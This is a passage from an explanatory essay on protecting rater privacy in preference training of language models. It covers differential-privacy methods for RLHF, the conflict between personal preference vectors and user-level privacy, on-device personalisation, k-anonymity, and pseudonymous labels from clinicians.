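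AUP-RLHF leaves the labels unchanged and adds noise during training. At each step, it draws a batch of raters and computes each rater's average gradient, the direction in which all of that person's comparisons, taken together, would push the model's weights. It checks that most of these averages lie close together, drops raters whose average is far from most others, and adds noise to the mean of the rest. A rater's average becomes more stable as they give more labels, so the method can use a stricter threshold for closeness and add less noise. For a fixed number of raters, collecting four times as many labels from each halves the error bound.

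Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,800 users, who each contributed 50 comparisons of Reddit summaries from TL;DR. At $\varepsilon = 3$, their method's effective noise was 0.46, compared with 1.18 for an earlier user-level method. At $\varepsilon = 1$, their noise was slightly higher than the earlier method's (2.43 against 2.40), although they say it is always lower.

The loss of accuracy was still severe. GPT-4 compared summaries from the privately trained models with summaries from the same models before preference training. At $\varepsilon = 3$, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so training on the preference data had made the models worse. Relaxing the guarantee to $\varepsilon = 8$ raised AUP-RLHF's win rate from 39% to 63% with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. But $e^8$ is almost 3,000, so the relaxed guarantee does little to limit what the model could reveal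 about someone.

The guarantee is a form of label privacy, which treats the prompts and responses as public and protects only the rater's choices. It wouldn't protect a rater's race or age if the model also used those as inputs.

Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt, the two responses and the choice between them. They add noise only while training the reward model. Differential privacy allows anyone to process a private output further without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the original data. Cho and Sun can therefore use the private reward model to re-rank responses from an existing chatbot without further privacy loss. This avoids training the chatbot itself with noise, which could make it worse.

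In theory, privacy adds a separate term to the ordinary error from limited data. In tests on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the method did better than existing private methods at every privacy level Cho and Sun tried. This comparison with other private methods doesn't measure how much privacy reduced quality. Confining the noise to the reward model also doesn't guarantee an improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the labels also affected the chatbots only through a reward model, and the chatbots still got worse at $\varepsilon = 3$.

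Cho and Sun's guarantee applies to one record at a time. Someone who contributes 20 records faces the same multiplication as before, so the guarantee wouldn't be enough for a system that deliberately links a rater's choices.

### Why a personal vector conflicts with the guarantee

User-level differential privacy limits how much one person can influence what the developer releases. A personal vector is meant to carry that person's influence, so including it in the release directly conflicts with this limit.

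Suppose again that there are two equally common kinds of rater, and that the developer publishes a vector for each person. With $\delta = 0$, nobody can use a person's vector to tell which kind they are with accuracy above

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This ceiling is 62% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% at $\varepsilon = 3$. It applies both to an attacker and to the model meant to personalise its answers, so a guarantee strong enough to stop the attacker from making reliable inferences also stops the model from making them.

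AUP-RLHF avoids the conflict by fitting one set of weights for everyone, which assumes that raters share the same underlying preferences and differ only by chance. If their preferences do differ, the method can treat a minority's views as outliers. Suppose a batch contains two groups whose gradients are identical within each group but far apart between them. To pass the first check, raters must be close, on average, to at least 80% of the batch. If the minority makes up 10%, this average is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so the batch passes. The next step drops everyone who is close to fewer than half of the others, including the whole minority. If the minority makes up 20%, the average is only 68% and training stops. These examples ignore the random noise in the check. A wider tolerance would let the minority stay but would also require more noise.

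So the model could fail to learn from a rater who knows that a slur is reclaimed, because that rater's contribution could be treated as an outlier and then hidden by the noise. Some such loss is unavoidable under any user-level privacy guarantee. If only one rater in the pool knows the usage, a model that clearly reflected this knowledge would reveal that person's contribution.

### Keeping the vector with its owner

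Developers can reduce the privacy risk by releasing only what raters have in common. They train the shared part of the model with a user-level privacy guarantee and send it to each person's device, which computes the personal part. Privacy researchers call this a billboard model, because everyone reads the same public message and combines it with data that only they hold.

Reward factorisation fits this design well. The developer would train the shared features $\phi$ privately. A phone would then fit its owner's weights $w_u$ to the owner's comparisons with only a small logistic regression, and use those weights to rank several candidate responses. Neither the weights nor the comparisons would have to leave the phone. Barreto and colleagues' simulations suggest that ten comparisons can be enough to fit useful weights, although the features in those simulations contained no privacy noise.

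That noise may be tolerable if enough people take part. In the error bound for AUP-RLHF, the term due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of raters, while the ordinary statistical term is inversely proportional to its square root. Going from 1,800 raters to 180,000 would divide the first term by 100 and the second by 10. The developer of a popular chatbot could recruit that many people, but most labelling projects couldn't. The developer would also need a different training method, because AUP-RLHF assumes that raters share the same preferences, while factorisation requires learning how their preferences vary.

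The phone can still leak private information if it reports which of four candidates it ranked first. Each report can reveal up to two bits about the owner's preferences or anything else that affects the ranking. After enough reports, the developer could fit a copy of the vector. To prevent this, the phone has to keep its choices on the device, and the owner shouldn't quote the chosen response in the next message.

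This design works for someone who wants a chatbot to answer in a certain way, because that person both supplies the context and benefits from it. It doesn't work for a site that wants to run a simulated jury, since the developer needs every juror's predicted rating, or for a developer who wants to find out which paid raters misread the guidelines. Both uses require someone other than the rater to hold the linked labels.

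### Collecting less

The simplest way to reduce the privacy risk is to stop collecting demographics. This often has little effect on predictive accuracy. In Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, adding demographic attributes barely improved predictions when the model already had rater IDs. A developer who already links each rater's labels therefore has a weak case for asking about race or sexual orientation just to improve accuracy.

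Demographics have other uses, though. Gordon and colleagues needed to know which raters were Black to discover that the pooled model made larger errors for them. A jury with seats for particular groups needs the same information. For an audit, the developer can keep the attributes in a separate file and compute the error for each group without giving the attributes to the model. But if a group has only two or three members, even its average error reveals a lot about each of them.

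Developers can also ask less intrusive questions. For a reclaimed slur, asking "Have you heard people use this word for themselves?" gets closer to the reason for a rater's label than asking about race or sexuality, and may be easier to answer. The answer still carries some privacy risk because knowing the usage is some evidence of belonging to the group, though such evidence can be weak, as Jaggi and colleagues' poor guesses about LGBTQ+ status showed. Questions about attitudes can be more intrusive than demographic ones. Many people would rather give their age than have an employer store their score for hostile sexism.

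Coarser groups make people harder to single out. K-anonymity, a common rule, requires at least $k$ people to share each combination of attributes that appears in the data. In the invented pool of 1,000, replacing the five-year age band with one that covers 30% of raters, and dropping politics and sexual orientation, raises the average number of matches from 0.1 to 12. The model may lose some accuracy, but if the finer description helped mostly by acting as an ID, the lost accuracy came from identifying people.

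k-anonymity offers little protection if the developer also releases linked labels. The person who complained about a nasty comment would be just as easy to find with a broad age band, or with no attributes at all. Leaving out rater IDs altogether, as Gupta and colleagues did, removes the links between one person's labels, but the model can then no longer learn what makes anyone different from their group.

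As an intermediate option, the developer can give each rater a new code for every project. A model can still learn from the 20 or 50 labels a rater gives within a project, but someone with only the released data can't easily combine several projects into a longer record. If the developer also destroys the table of names after paying everyone, a later breach can't expose it, but the developer can't go back to the same people with further questions.

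### Pseudonymous labels from clinicians

The case for releasing labels with codes in place of raters' names is strongest when the raters are clinicians doing their ordinary work. A radiologist's opinion of a chest X-ray reveals almost nothing about the radiologist's politics or family life. The useful context is mostly professional, such as specialty and years of experience, so the dataset needn't include race or religion. Linking each clinician's labels is also valuable because disagreement may show that a diagnosis is uncertain or that one specialty notices something another misses. European law partly supports releasing coded labels. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymous data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people behind them.

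The privacy risk to clinicians seems low if hundreds take part, from many hospitals. It is higher in a typical project with four or five experts, whose names may appear on the resulting paper. A description such as "Cardiologist, over 20 years of experience" could then be enough to identify one of them, and colleagues may recognise others from the cases they reviewed. Patients also need protection, which replacing clinicians' names with codes does not provide.

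Identifying clinicians puts their professional reputations at risk. Anyone with labels linked to individual doctors can use Dawid and Skene's model to estimate each doctor's error rate, and a specialist who correctly sees a rare condition that the others miss would get the highest estimate. A hospital that wants to publish such data could describe each clinician only by a broad range of years of experience, or ask for each clinician's consent after showing them what the labels imply about them.
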